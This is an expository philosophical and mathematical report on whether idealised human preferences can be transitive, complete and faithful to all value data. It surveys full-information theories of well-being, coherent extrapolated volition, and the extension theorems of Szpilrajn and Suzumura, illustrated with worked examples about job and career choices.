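# Whether idealised human preferences can be transitive, complete and faithful to all the data on what people value

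## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Idealised preferences are the preferences a person would have under better conditions, usually full information and sound reasoning. Many philosophers use them to explain what is good for a person. On their view, called the full-information theory, something is good for her if she would want it for herself once she knew the facts and had thought them through. In work on artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

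Suppose Nora has to choose between her current job in the city, a job abroad, and a job in the town where her mother lives. She prefers the job abroad to the city job because the work is more interesting. She prefers the city job to the one near her mother because it pays better. But she prefers the job near her mother to the one abroad, and she formed that preference during a month when her mother was in hospital and Nora was badly frightened. She also wishes pay mattered less to her.

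A trustee choosing for Nora, or a programmer writing software to do so, would need a model of what she would prefer if she were better informed and thought more clearly. The model would have to settle which job comes first and still be recognisably a model of Nora, including her worries. People who want such a model usually set three conditions: the idealised preferences should be transitive (roughly, they should not run in a circle), complete (for every pair of options, she prefers one or is indifferent), and faithful to all the data on what she values. Whether one set of preferences can meet all three depends a good deal on how exactly the conditions are defined.

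### Transitivity and completeness

A preference is a comparison. Nora prefers one option to another when she takes it to be more desirable, or more worth choosing. The options have to exclude one another, or the comparison becomes ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog or, if she already owns a cat, that she would like both.

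Logicians usually start from weak preference and define the other notions from it. "A ≽ B" means that, in a person's own view, A is at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, she strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, she is indifferent. If neither holds, she has a preference gap, meaning that she neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them.

Gaps in a person's preferences are easy to confuse with indifference. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay by the online writer niplav, distinguishes them with a diagram. Each option is a dot, and an arrow runs from A to B whenever the person ranks A at least as high as B. Two options have arrows in both directions if the person is indifferent between them, and no arrow if there is a gap.

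Transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok for a holiday, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, must like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. Nora's preferences break this condition because they form a cycle, running from abroad to city to her mother's town and back to abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a car buyer whose preferences may form a cycle in the same way, because the buyer compares one pair of cars mainly on speed, the next on safety and the last on looks. Philosophers disagree about whether such a cycle must be a mistake.

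Completeness is the condition that for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. People can often choose without complete preferences. Someone picking from five objects who knows which one she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. But some gaps in her preferences may remain even after long thought. For example, she may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct.

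How plausible completeness is depends on what we mean by a preference. Some economists identify preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose. On that reading, completeness follows automatically, since a person who has to pick will pick something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and a person may have no judgement about how two options compare. If Nora had to decide by Friday and took the city job because the form was on her desk, her choice would be a poor guide to whether she judged that job better.

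### Value data and coverage

Nora made three comparisons, but she also wishes that pay mattered less. That wish does not rank any jobs, but a model that ignored it would miss something about what she values. "Value data" therefore means everything that bears on what a person values: her choices, statements, considered judgements, feelings and regrets, and also her meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to settle conflicts among them. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) supports this wide definition. It treats preference judgements as evidence about values but not as a substitute for them, because choices in a particular context do not capture everything people value.

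The term "data" has a precedent in moral philosophy. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) stresses that, on this view, a philosopher may not throw out convictions merely to make the system simpler. Ross had right and wrong in mind, whereas value data concern what one particular person cares about, but a theory of that person's values may not throw out data merely for simplicity either.

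"Full coverage" has no standard formal definition, so this report uses two of its own. *Strict coverage* means that a model agrees with every item of value data. *Corrected coverage* means that it agrees with every item except those that a rule, fixed in advance, marks as errors.

Coverage is easily confused with completeness, but completeness concerns pairs of options, while coverage concerns items of data. If Nora's three jobs were drawn from a hat and ranked in the order they were drawn, the ranking would be complete and transitive but not based on anything about Nora. If we added a fourth job that she had never thought about and recorded only the comparisons she had actually made, the record would be faithful to all of those comparisons but incomplete, because it wouldn't compare the fourth job with the others.

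The two demands can also conflict. If Nora has never considered a pair of jobs, a model can rank them without contradicting her. But if she has considered them at length and concluded that neither is better and that they are not equally good, her conclusion is itself value data, and any complete ranking contradicts it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) finds that people often judge two options incommensurable (without a common measure), whereas AI agents never do. The paper argues that when a person chooses between such options anyway, her choice cannot reveal her values, because she had no preference between them.

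Strict coverage can be defeated without a cycle if someone answers the same question differently on two occasions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor who says one day that a district should spread medical resources equitably across its hospitals, and the next day that it should treat as many patients as possible, though nothing relevant has changed. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, they asked which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the presentation to make the repetition harder to notice. On the controversial pairs, participants changed their answers around 10–18% of the time. Accidental choices explain little of this, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated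 pairs they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

A larger study by some of the same researchers had similar results. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their response to a repeated kidney case about 6–20% of the time on average. Their responses were more stable when nearly all the patients' features favoured the same patient than when the features favoured different patients.

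If each answer expresses a strict preference, no ranking can agree with both. One way to soften the conflict is to read a forced choice of A over B as showing only that A is at least as good as B, so that two opposite choices amount to indifference. That may be right for some of the kidney cases, but it does not fit the doctor, who states a definite preference each time. The other way is to date every item, so that Monday's preference and Tuesday's no longer contradict each other. The model then satisfies strict coverage, but it only records what was preferred on each day. The district still has to allocate its resources, and the two recorded preferences call for incompatible allocations.

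### Which data may count as errors

So some data will have to be set aside, and it is hard to say which. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, or neither when a person's moral preferences change. They would like it to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. A rule for corrected coverage has to make that kind of distinction before anyone sees which ranking results.

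The best-known candidate is John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their moral principles and judgements until the principles and judgements agree with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls admits only "considered" judgements. The person making them should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls would also discard judgements she makes hesitantly.

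Rawls designed this filter for questions of justice, and it doesn't fit questions about a person's own good well. Nora has a personal stake in every comparison she makes, so the clause about self-interest would discard nearly all her preferences about jobs. If we keep only the clause about fear, we discard her preference for the job near her mother over the job abroad. That leaves a consistent ranking, with the job abroad first, then the city job, then the job near her mother. Another rule that looks just as sensible is to discount any preference that rests on a motive she wishes were weaker. This rule discards her preference for the city job over the job near her mother, which rested on pay. The job near her mother then ranks first, followed by the job abroad and the city job.

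The job near her mother has moved from last place to first. Both rankings are transitive and complete, and each agrees with all the comparisons its own rule accepts. Her wish about pay fits badly with the first ranking, which still uses pay to choose between the city and her mother's town, but it is unclear how such a wish should count for or against a ranking of jobs. Fixing a rule in advance stops the modeller from cheating, but it does not show that the rule is the right one.

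Filters can also remove judgements that should have been considered. Joseph Raz objected to Rawls's clause about hesitation. He argued that a judgement held without confidence is likely to be rejected during reflection, but that lack of confidence is no reason to exclude it beforehand. If someone with far-right commitments feels a faint and uncertain pull towards equality and liberty, a confidence filter removes that pull and leaves the commitments in place. This fits Catherine Elgin's warning, reported in the same encyclopedia entry, that a set of views may be coherent only through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations".

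Corrected coverage rules out no ranking unless the rule for identifying errors is fixed in advance. If a modeller may call an item an error because it does not fit, even the list from the hat passes, since the modeller can count all of Nora's protests as mistakes. Counting whatever breaks transitivity as an error has the same result, though less obviously. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises a habit of this kind in behavioural economics, where researchers treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. According to the paper, this practice assumes that a rational agent is trapped inside each person's psychology. The transitivity rule would also fail to give Nora a single ranking, because deleting any of the three links in her cycle restores a ranking, and each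 deletion puts a different job on top.

Ross's standard is better on this point because it does not depend on the shape of the final ranking. He would reject a conviction only when it conflicts with others "which stand better the test of reflection", although someone still has to judge which convictions those are in each conflict.

### Why anyone wants all three together

Transitivity and completeness are attractive because together they let us represent a person's preferences with numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a higher number means a more preferred option and equal numbers mean indifference. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

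No utility function can represent a cycle or a gap, because numbers cannot form a cycle and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. To prove the other direction, we can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A scores no lower than B. If A is not at least as good as B, then by completeness B ≻ A. B's count then includes everything in A's count plus B itself, which A's count lacks, so B scores higher. On the ranking that favours her mother's town, Nora's jobs score 3, 2 and 1.

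Anyone who has these numbers can choose for Nora from any selection of the jobs by picking the one with the highest number, which is why the idea appeals to people who design decision-making systems. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that compares CEV with philosophers' theories of idealised advisers, Yudkowsky wrote that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function, but that extracting one from an accurate and therefore messy model of a human being is not simple. The theorem doesn't help with the extraction, because it holds for any list, including the one from the hat, and only coverage ties the numbers to Nora.

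The numbers show only the order of her preferences, so 100, 2 and 1 would describe her as well as 3, 2 and 1. Order is enough when outcomes are certain, but not if the job abroad might fall through. Weighing a risk involves averaging the numbers, and changing them can change which average is higher even if their order stays the same. For example, an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5 and loses to an even chance of 2 or 4, which averages 3. If the 5 becomes a 10, the four outcomes keep their order, but the first gamble now averages 5 and wins.

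John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over risky options amount to maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Continuity requires that when B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into two options, with the same probability, never reverses the preference between them.

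## How idealised preferences are constructed

Utility theorems take a person's preferences as given. Anyone who wants idealised preferences has to construct them first by deciding which person to start from, what to change about her, whose opinion to consult after the change, and what to ask. Philosophers have made these decisions differently since the nineteenth century, and two theories based on "full information" can imply different advice for the same person.

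### Changing the person

Giving people accurate information is the easiest change to defend. In an example from *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, someone wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. If we correct the belief, the desire goes away. But people can know a fact without fully appreciating what it means, so many theorists also want the idealised person to imagine the facts vividly. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives but is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. He would give the money away if he pictured those lives more vividly.

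Other theorists require the idealised person to be calm. In Carlsmith's example, Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really doesn't want to, but he would want himself to do it if he could think about it dispassionately. So Ernesto needs to feel less, which is the opposite of what Denny needs.

Nora came to prefer a job near her mother to a job abroad during a month when she was badly frightened. A theorist who stresses calm will ask her again once the fear has passed. A theorist who stresses vividness may ask her to picture her mother alone in a hospital bed, and the preference may then return, even though Nora could have exactly the same information in both cases.

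There are also two ways to specify the improved person. Idealisation, in the narrow sense, lists the traits she should have, such as knowledge of every relevant fact, without saying how she acquired them. Extrapolation starts from the actual person and specifies what happens to her, such as which books she reads, which people she meets and how many years she spends thinking. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* draws this distinction in a note and classes CEV as extrapolation, but otherwise uses "idealised" for both kinds of person. An extrapolated person need not be ideal in any way, because the specified events could include Nora going a week without sleep.

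Many different beings may fit the same list of traits. Carlsmith suspects that a being with full information would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. If all we know about such a being is that it knows everything and somehow resembles Nora, the question of what she would want if she were that being may have no clear answer. Extrapolation keeps a closer link to Nora because each stage develops from the one before, but where she ends up may depend on the order in which she learns things.

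### The versions from Sidgwick to Harsanyi

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, gave the idea its classic form in *The Methods of Ethics*. He considered the view that a person's good is what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get it. This idealisation changes only her foresight, and only her desires for her own life count. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, notes that Sidgwick ultimately did not endorse the view, though it later inspired John Rawls.

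Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal-observer theory is about ethics in general and doesn't start from any particular person. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. In Firth's view, calling an act right means saying that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer might tell Nora whether it would be wrong to leave her mother. It is less clear what the observer could tell her about which job would suit her, because the observer has no career and no mother in that town.

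In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls identifies a particular person's good with the whole plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan. She chooses by asking which plan would best realise her more fundamental desires. Rawls therefore holds some of her desires fixed and uses them to judge the rest.

Richard Brandt tested desires instead of plans. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995), a critic of full-information theories, describes as exposing desires to as much criticism from facts and logic as possible. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, whereas Sidgwick asks for perfect information. If the company abroad were going to fold next year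 for reasons that nobody could yet discover, a person would foresee the collapse under Sidgwick's account but might not under Brandt's.

In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, "always reasoned with the greatest possible care" and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. If fear is a bad state for choosing in, Nora's preference for the job near her mother counts on this definition only if she would still have it when she was calm. Sidgwick's forecast does not include this condition about state of mind.

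### The filmgoer and the adviser

Suppose a person's good is whatever her fully informed self would want for itself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* illustrates the problem with this theory using someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. She should look up the session times. Her fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up, so the theory implies that looking them up has no value for her. The same goes for asking directions, getting a second opinion, or anything else that is worth doing because one is ignorant.

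In James Griffin's caviar example, which Heathwood discusses, the informed self has a taste that the actual person lacks, whereas the actual filmgoer had needs that her informed self lacked. Griffin would want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but his actual palate is untrained, so giving him caviar now would not benefit him.

Peter Railton's solution, in a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), uses an actual person, A, and an idealised version of him, A+. A+ is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless instrumental rationality (skill at choosing means to one's ends). Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ would want for himself. The filmgoer's informed self knows that in the filmgoer's place she wouldn't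 know the times, so she wants the filmgoer to look them up. Griffin's informed self can want caviar for himself and something plainer for Griffin.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, and so wants him to want clear liquids. Lonnie, who doesn't know this, drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, feels better, and over several trips develops a taste for clear drinks when he is ill. Railton argues that experience often brings people's wants closer to their interests in this way, though unreliably. If so, a modeller can learn something about what A+ would want from how a person fares after getting what she wanted, without having to simulate A+.

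The adviser still needs some basis for the advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, objects that the theory gives no standard for adjusting the informed self's wishes to suit the actual self. If the informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self, we would not conclude that hard labour was good for the actual self, but would suspect the informed self of a perverse wish to see him suffer. Heathwood imagines an adviser so disgusted by the actual person's ignorance that he thinks he should be shot if he ever becomes that ignorant himself. Railton asks A+ to imagine being in A's position, which should discourage indifference, but people can feel contempt for a position even while imagining themselves in it.

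Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer suggests that the adviser may offer only advice that the actual person could reasonably accept, at least in principle. If she couldn't follow the justification herself, someone she has good reason to trust should be able to. Suppose a man's informed self converts to a religion when the evidence permits conversion but doesn't require it, and now wants his actual self to convert too. If converting would be unreasonable from the actual man's point of view, his informed self has no justification for wanting it on his behalf. Shemmer thinks that only a version of the theory with such a limit is coherent and definite, but argues that this version fits poorly with ordinary ideas of well-being.

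### How much coherence each version requires

None of these definitions includes transitivity and completeness as conditions. Some require a weaker kind of coherence, and some leave it to the improved person to become coherent.

| Version | Whose verdict | About what | Coherence the definition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | The person, with perfect foresight | Her own life | A strength for every desire |
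| Firth | Any ideal observer | Ethical questions | Consistency |
| Rawls | The person, after reflection | Whole plans of life | A best plan |
| Brandt (1979) | The person, after cognitive psychotherapy | Each of her desires | Agreement with facts and logic |
| Harsanyi | The person, informed and in a fit state of mind | Her options | Careful reasoning |
| Railton | The person, informed and with unlimited powers of thought | What her actual self should want | Sound choice of means |

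Sidgwick's version comes closest to guaranteeing both conditions, because he supposed that informed desires would be as strong as their objects were desirable. If every desire has a strength on one scale, the strengths work as a utility function, so the preferences have no cycles or gaps. But Sidgwick assumed that the scale exists. Nora could not learn from a perfect forecast of each job how much interesting work is worth an hour a week with her mother.

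Firth required consistency, which stops an observer from both approving and disapproving of the same act in the same circumstances. Whether it also forbids cycles depends on how consistency is defined. Firth's theory can also leave gaps, because an ethical claim is true only if every ideal observer would react in the relevant way. If two ideal observers prefer different acts, neither act counts as better. Brandt gave a comparative version in *Ethical Theory* (1959), on which x is better than y if anyone who was impartial, calm and fully informed about x and y would prefer x. The observer needs to know only about the two things being compared. The definition allows different considerations to dominate in different pairs, as when a car buyer compares one pair of cars on speed and the next on looks.

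Rawls's account places the weakest requirements on a person's preferences. For her to have a good in his sense, she must prefer one plan to all the others, but she need not be able to rank the plans she rejects. The account fails only if her preferences among the leading plans form a cycle or if she can't compare those plans. Brandt's therapy produces a set of desires, each of which may survive criticism without fitting the others. For example, Nora may be right that the work abroad is more interesting, that the city job pays better, and that her mother needs her.

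Harsanyi's requirement of careful reasoning would correct a preference that rested on a misread salary. If transitivity is a requirement of rationality, as many philosophers think, a careful reasoner will also avoid cycles, but the requirement doesn't determine which preference she should give up to do so. It also doesn't guarantee completeness, since someone can reason flawlessly about losing the pyramids and losing the panda and conclude that neither loss would be worse and that they would not be equally bad.

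Railton writes that A+'s views about what to want in A's place generate a ranking, but he does not argue that the ranking is complete. He distinguishes what is good for A in some respect from what is good for A on balance. To judge what is good for A on balance, A+ has to weigh A's ends against each other, but instrumental rationality is only about how to achieve ends.

Carlsmith's example of Francene shows how easily a description of idealisation can assume which preferences will result. Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays to swap her tickets accordingly. If she thought about the money she was losing, she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last. Her losses give her a reason to break the cycle but, as with Nora's cycle, giving up any one of the three preferences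 would do that. We know that she would give up her preference for Los Angeles over New York only because Carlsmith stipulates it.

### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

In his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asked what justifies idealising preferences. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a working battery, because the watch might be wrong. If the time were whatever your watch displayed, checking would be pointless. According to subjectivists about well-being, things are good for a person because she desires them. Her desires would then be like a watch that determines the time, and it is hard to see why anyone should improve them. Improving them so that they indicate her good more reliably makes sense only if her good doesn't depend on them.

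Enoch concluded that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but people often want things that are plainly bad for them. Idealised desires give more plausible results, but choosing them for that reason looks ad hoc. He made an exception for philosophers who openly aim to revise the ordinary concept of value. Sobel (2009) observed in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this is a large exception, since many of the best-known idealisers describe their project that way.

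Sobel's main reply is that we can improve the conditions of a choice without assuming that there is an independently correct choice. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, for example, a careful tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, vary the order and run the test double-blind. These steps are meant to make her respond to the ice cream and not to the lingering taste of toothpaste. They don't assume that she has a correct favourite independent of what she likes. Information does something similar for desires. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she imagines it. With more information, her desire would be a response to the marriage as it would be.

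Sobel also doubts that idealisers rigged their standard to reach particular answers, since someone trying to do that would hardly choose one as obscure as the desires of a fully informed person. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Railton's version does not fit neatly on either side of Enoch's dilemma. He holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, and that these facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. Lonnie-Plus therefore seems to track Lonnie's good as the watch tracks the time. But the facts matter to Lonnie's good because of how they would shape his wants if he understood them.

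Sobel's reply justifies giving people information, but it justifies much less than idealisers usually ask for. Suppose someone in the ice cream test tastes every mouthful accurately and prefers vanilla to pistachio, pistachio to coffee, and coffee to vanilla. The reason for cleansing her palate is not a reason to discard any of these results. Likewise, a reason to tell Nora the facts about three jobs is not by itself a reason to make her preferences transitive or complete. Sobel's rationale supports calming her only in some cases. If fear makes Nora imagine the job abroad as lonelier than it would be, calming her improves her picture of the job. But if she sees the job accurately and fear only makes her care more about her mother, the rationale doesn't apply. Even where it does apply, perhaps nobody can satisfy it fully, since Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that one person could not experience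 all the lives she would need to compare.

### Whether actual desires are enough

Some subjectivists accept part of Enoch's point and drop idealisation. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. An idealiser would say that he wouldn't want the pie if he knew. Heathwood says instead that eating the pie would be good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because being ill would frustrate many of his other actual desires, such as going on a hike. This explanation doesn't depend on guessing that a better-informed Heathwood would lose his appetite for pie. It also avoids the trouble with caviar, since Griffin doesn't actually want any.

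Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, relies on people's actual intrinsic desires, their desires for things for their own sake. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, her disappointment is a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, discusses a case that seems to favour idealisation, in which people who live under oppression adapt their wishes to what they can get. He argues that a theory without idealisation can explain why their well-being shouldn't be restricted to fulfilling those adapted wishes.

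These theories handle mistakes well, but they must also handle conflicts between desires. Heathwood has to weigh one desire against several others to conclude that the pie is bad for him overall. He describes two ways to judge a whole life. We can add up the value of every fulfilled desire in it and subtract the frustrated ones, or we can ask which life the person most wants to lead. The two methods can give different rankings, because someone may prefer a life in which fewer of her preferences come true. Adding gives every life a number, so the ranking must be transitive and complete, but it may contradict her own comparisons between lives. Asking her preserves those comparisons, including any cycles and gaps. So a trustee who relies on Nora's actual desires faces much the same choice as one who idealises them.

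### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith asks what would make one idealisation procedure the right one, even if some idealisation is justified. He contrasts human beings with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is stored in a particular slot in its software. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the slot still held the same goal. But we wouldn't need idealisation to find out what Clippy valued, because we could just read the slot. Human beings seem to have no such slot. Their values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits, so there is nothing to check the improved person against. Brainwashing, like idealisation, would give Nora different preferences, and the theory has to explain why brainwashing doesn't count as idealisation.

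One option is to choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, since someone who knew everything would have nothing left to learn. But information can change people in ways that are hard to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too would call it brainwashing now, but after reading it he would say it had opened his eyes. It is unclear whether a fully informed version of him should have read it.

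Carlsmith describes a more extreme and harder case, in which a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. This being can't explain the appeal to him, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Knowing all the facts also doesn't settle how to weigh values against one another. Reflective equilibrium, for example, may give more weight to simple principles or to particular intuitions. Carlsmith credits Nick Beckstead with suggesting that we use whatever balance works in science. But scientists favour simplicity because it helps them find an independent truth, and subjectivists think there is no such truth about values.

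The next option is to choose the procedure using the person's actual attitudes. Nora wishes that pay mattered less to her, so perhaps her idealised self should care less about pay. But she may be as divided about procedures as she is about jobs. It also isn't clear why a wish about her desires should take priority over the desires themselves. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't have it. Most people would favour the wish, but Harriet actually has both attitudes. Similarly, Nora may want her preferences to be coherent, but that is just one more desire, and she might not think it worth giving up something she cherishes. This option also treats her as infallible about procedures, though some people would happily endorse one that locked in their present beliefs and left them ignorant for good.

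We could ask which procedure a person would choose if she were idealised, but we would first need to decide how to idealise her. We could accept any procedure that the person it produces would endorse. Carlsmith replies that this test is too easy to pass, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could well be grateful for the brainwashing. We could instead have a better procedure check the first one, and a still better one check that. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step, and then asks why we should stop there rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years.

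Whether this regress is vicious depends on what the procedure is for. Suppose its result is what makes something good for Nora, and a procedure has authority only if a better procedure with authority has approved it. Then each procedure can get its authority only from a better one, and the series never ends. More time or more copies wouldn't help. A theorist can exempt one procedure from needing approval, but must then explain why it deserves the exemption.

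The regress would be harmless in practice if every procedure beyond a certain point gave the same ranking, because it wouldn't matter where we stopped. Carlsmith treats this as a hope, and it is a demanding one because the results would have to agree across different kinds of procedure as well as longer runs of the same kind. Agreement also wouldn't explain why the shared result had authority over Nora, though that might not matter to a trustee.

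A trustee may need only a procedure that is better than relying on Nora's present opinion. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposes taking "little baby steps", where the person at each step approves the next. Nora might first ask for a good night's sleep, and the rested Nora might ask for a month to think. The series starts from the actual person, so the first step doesn't depend on the last. This is a version of choosing by her actual attitudes, and it has some of the same difficulties. Christiano grants that even simple steps involve value judgements and could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. He also expects the method to become much less useful once the most obvious problems are solved.

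We could also accept that several procedures are reasonable and act on whatever their results have in common. Carlsmith, for example, is confident that none of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Of the two rules for correcting Nora's preferences, one discounts her fear and the other her interest in pay, but both rank the job abroad above the city job, so a trustee can safely turn down the city job. The rules disagree about the two remaining jobs, which leaves a preference gap in the choice Nora still has to make. Carlsmith thinks a person in this position has to choose for herself, and that her choice partly creates her values. If he is right, a trustee who completes the ranking for her is not reporting a preference she already had.

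## When the three conditions can be met together

A simple, exact mathematical test shows whether a trustee can complete a person's ranking and keep it transitive without contradicting any of her value data. Only some sets of data pass, and those that do usually fit several rankings, so the test doesn't determine which one the trustee should use.

The test applies only to comparisons, weak or strict. A modeller has to leave out other value data, such as Nora's wish that pay mattered less to her, or translate them into comparisons. Under corrected coverage, the modeller first applies the rule for errors, then tests the comparisons that the rule accepts.

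### The theorems of Szpilrajn and Suzumura

In *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, Szpilrajn (1930) proved that every strict partial order extends to a complete one. A strict partial order is a set of strict preferences that is transitive and never ranks an option above itself, though it may leave some pairs unranked. We can therefore rank all of those pairs without dropping or reversing any of the original preferences or creating a cycle.

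People's preferences are rarely this neat. They include indifference, and the record of them is usually incomplete. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C may never have compared A with C. *Suzumura Consistency* (Bossert 2008) traces how economists extended the theorem to messier data. Kenneth Arrow stated a version that allows indifference, and Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968. In 1976 Kotaro Suzumura showed that a set of preferences has an ordering extension if and only if it contains no cycle with at least one strict step.

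An ordering extension of a set of preferences is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every preference in the set, including the strict ones. When the data consist of comparisons, a ranking is an ordering extension of the data exactly when it meets transitivity, completeness and strict coverage.

The pattern that Suzumura's condition forbids is

x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₙ ≻ x₁.

No ranking can contain a cycle with a strict step. Going along the chain from x₁, each option ranks no higher than the one before, so xₙ ranks no higher than x₁, but the last step puts xₙ above x₁. If a cycle has no strict steps, we can rank all its options as equal. Nora's cycle of three jobs has three strict steps, so no ranking agrees with all her comparisons.

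The condition is weaker than transitivity, since it allows missing comparisons. But Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, note that the two are equivalent when preferences are complete. If a person has already compared every pair, there are no comparisons left to add, so her preferences meet the condition only if they are already transitive.

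### Building the ranking

We still need to show that a ranking exists whenever the data contain no forbidden cycle. Lahiri (2002) proves this for a finite set of options in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* by constructing a ranking one layer at a time.

Say that x *leads to* y if a chain of preferences runs down from x to y, and that x *beats* y if x leads to y but y doesn't lead back to x. In a finite set of options, at least one must be unbeaten. Otherwise we could keep moving from each option to one that beats it, and we would eventually return to an option we had already visited. Every option on that loop would lead to every other, so none of them would beat any other after all.

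The top layer contains all the unbeaten options. Once these are removed, some of the remaining options become unbeaten, and they form the second layer. This process continues until no options remain. The layers form a complete and transitive ranking because they are in order and each option is in exactly one of them.

This ranking also agrees with all the data. Suppose the data include x ≻ y. Then y can't lead back to x, because that would complete a forbidden cycle, so x beats y. While x remains, y can't join a layer, so x ranks higher. Now suppose the data include only x ≽ y. If y doesn't lead back to x, the same argument puts x higher. If y does lead back to x, exactly the same options beat both, so they join the same layer and rank as equal, which is consistent with x ≽ y.

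### Four possible lives

Suppose Omar is thinking about four lives he could lead, as an actor (A), a baker (B), a carpenter (C) or a doctor (D). So far he has only two preferences. He would rather be an actor than a baker, and a carpenter than a doctor.

There are 24 ways to rank four lives without ties. Half of them put A above B, and half of those put C above D, which leaves six:

- A, B, C, D
- A, C, B, D
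- A, C, D, B
- C, A, B, D
- C, A, D, B
- C, D, A, B

Lahiri's method produces none of these six rankings. It puts A and C together in the top layer and B and D together below them, although Omar never said either pair was equal. If we allow ties, thirteen rankings fit his two preferences.

Now suppose Omar decides he would rather be a doctor than an actor. His preferences then form a single chain, from C to D to A to B, and only the last ranking on the list fits them, even if ties are allowed.

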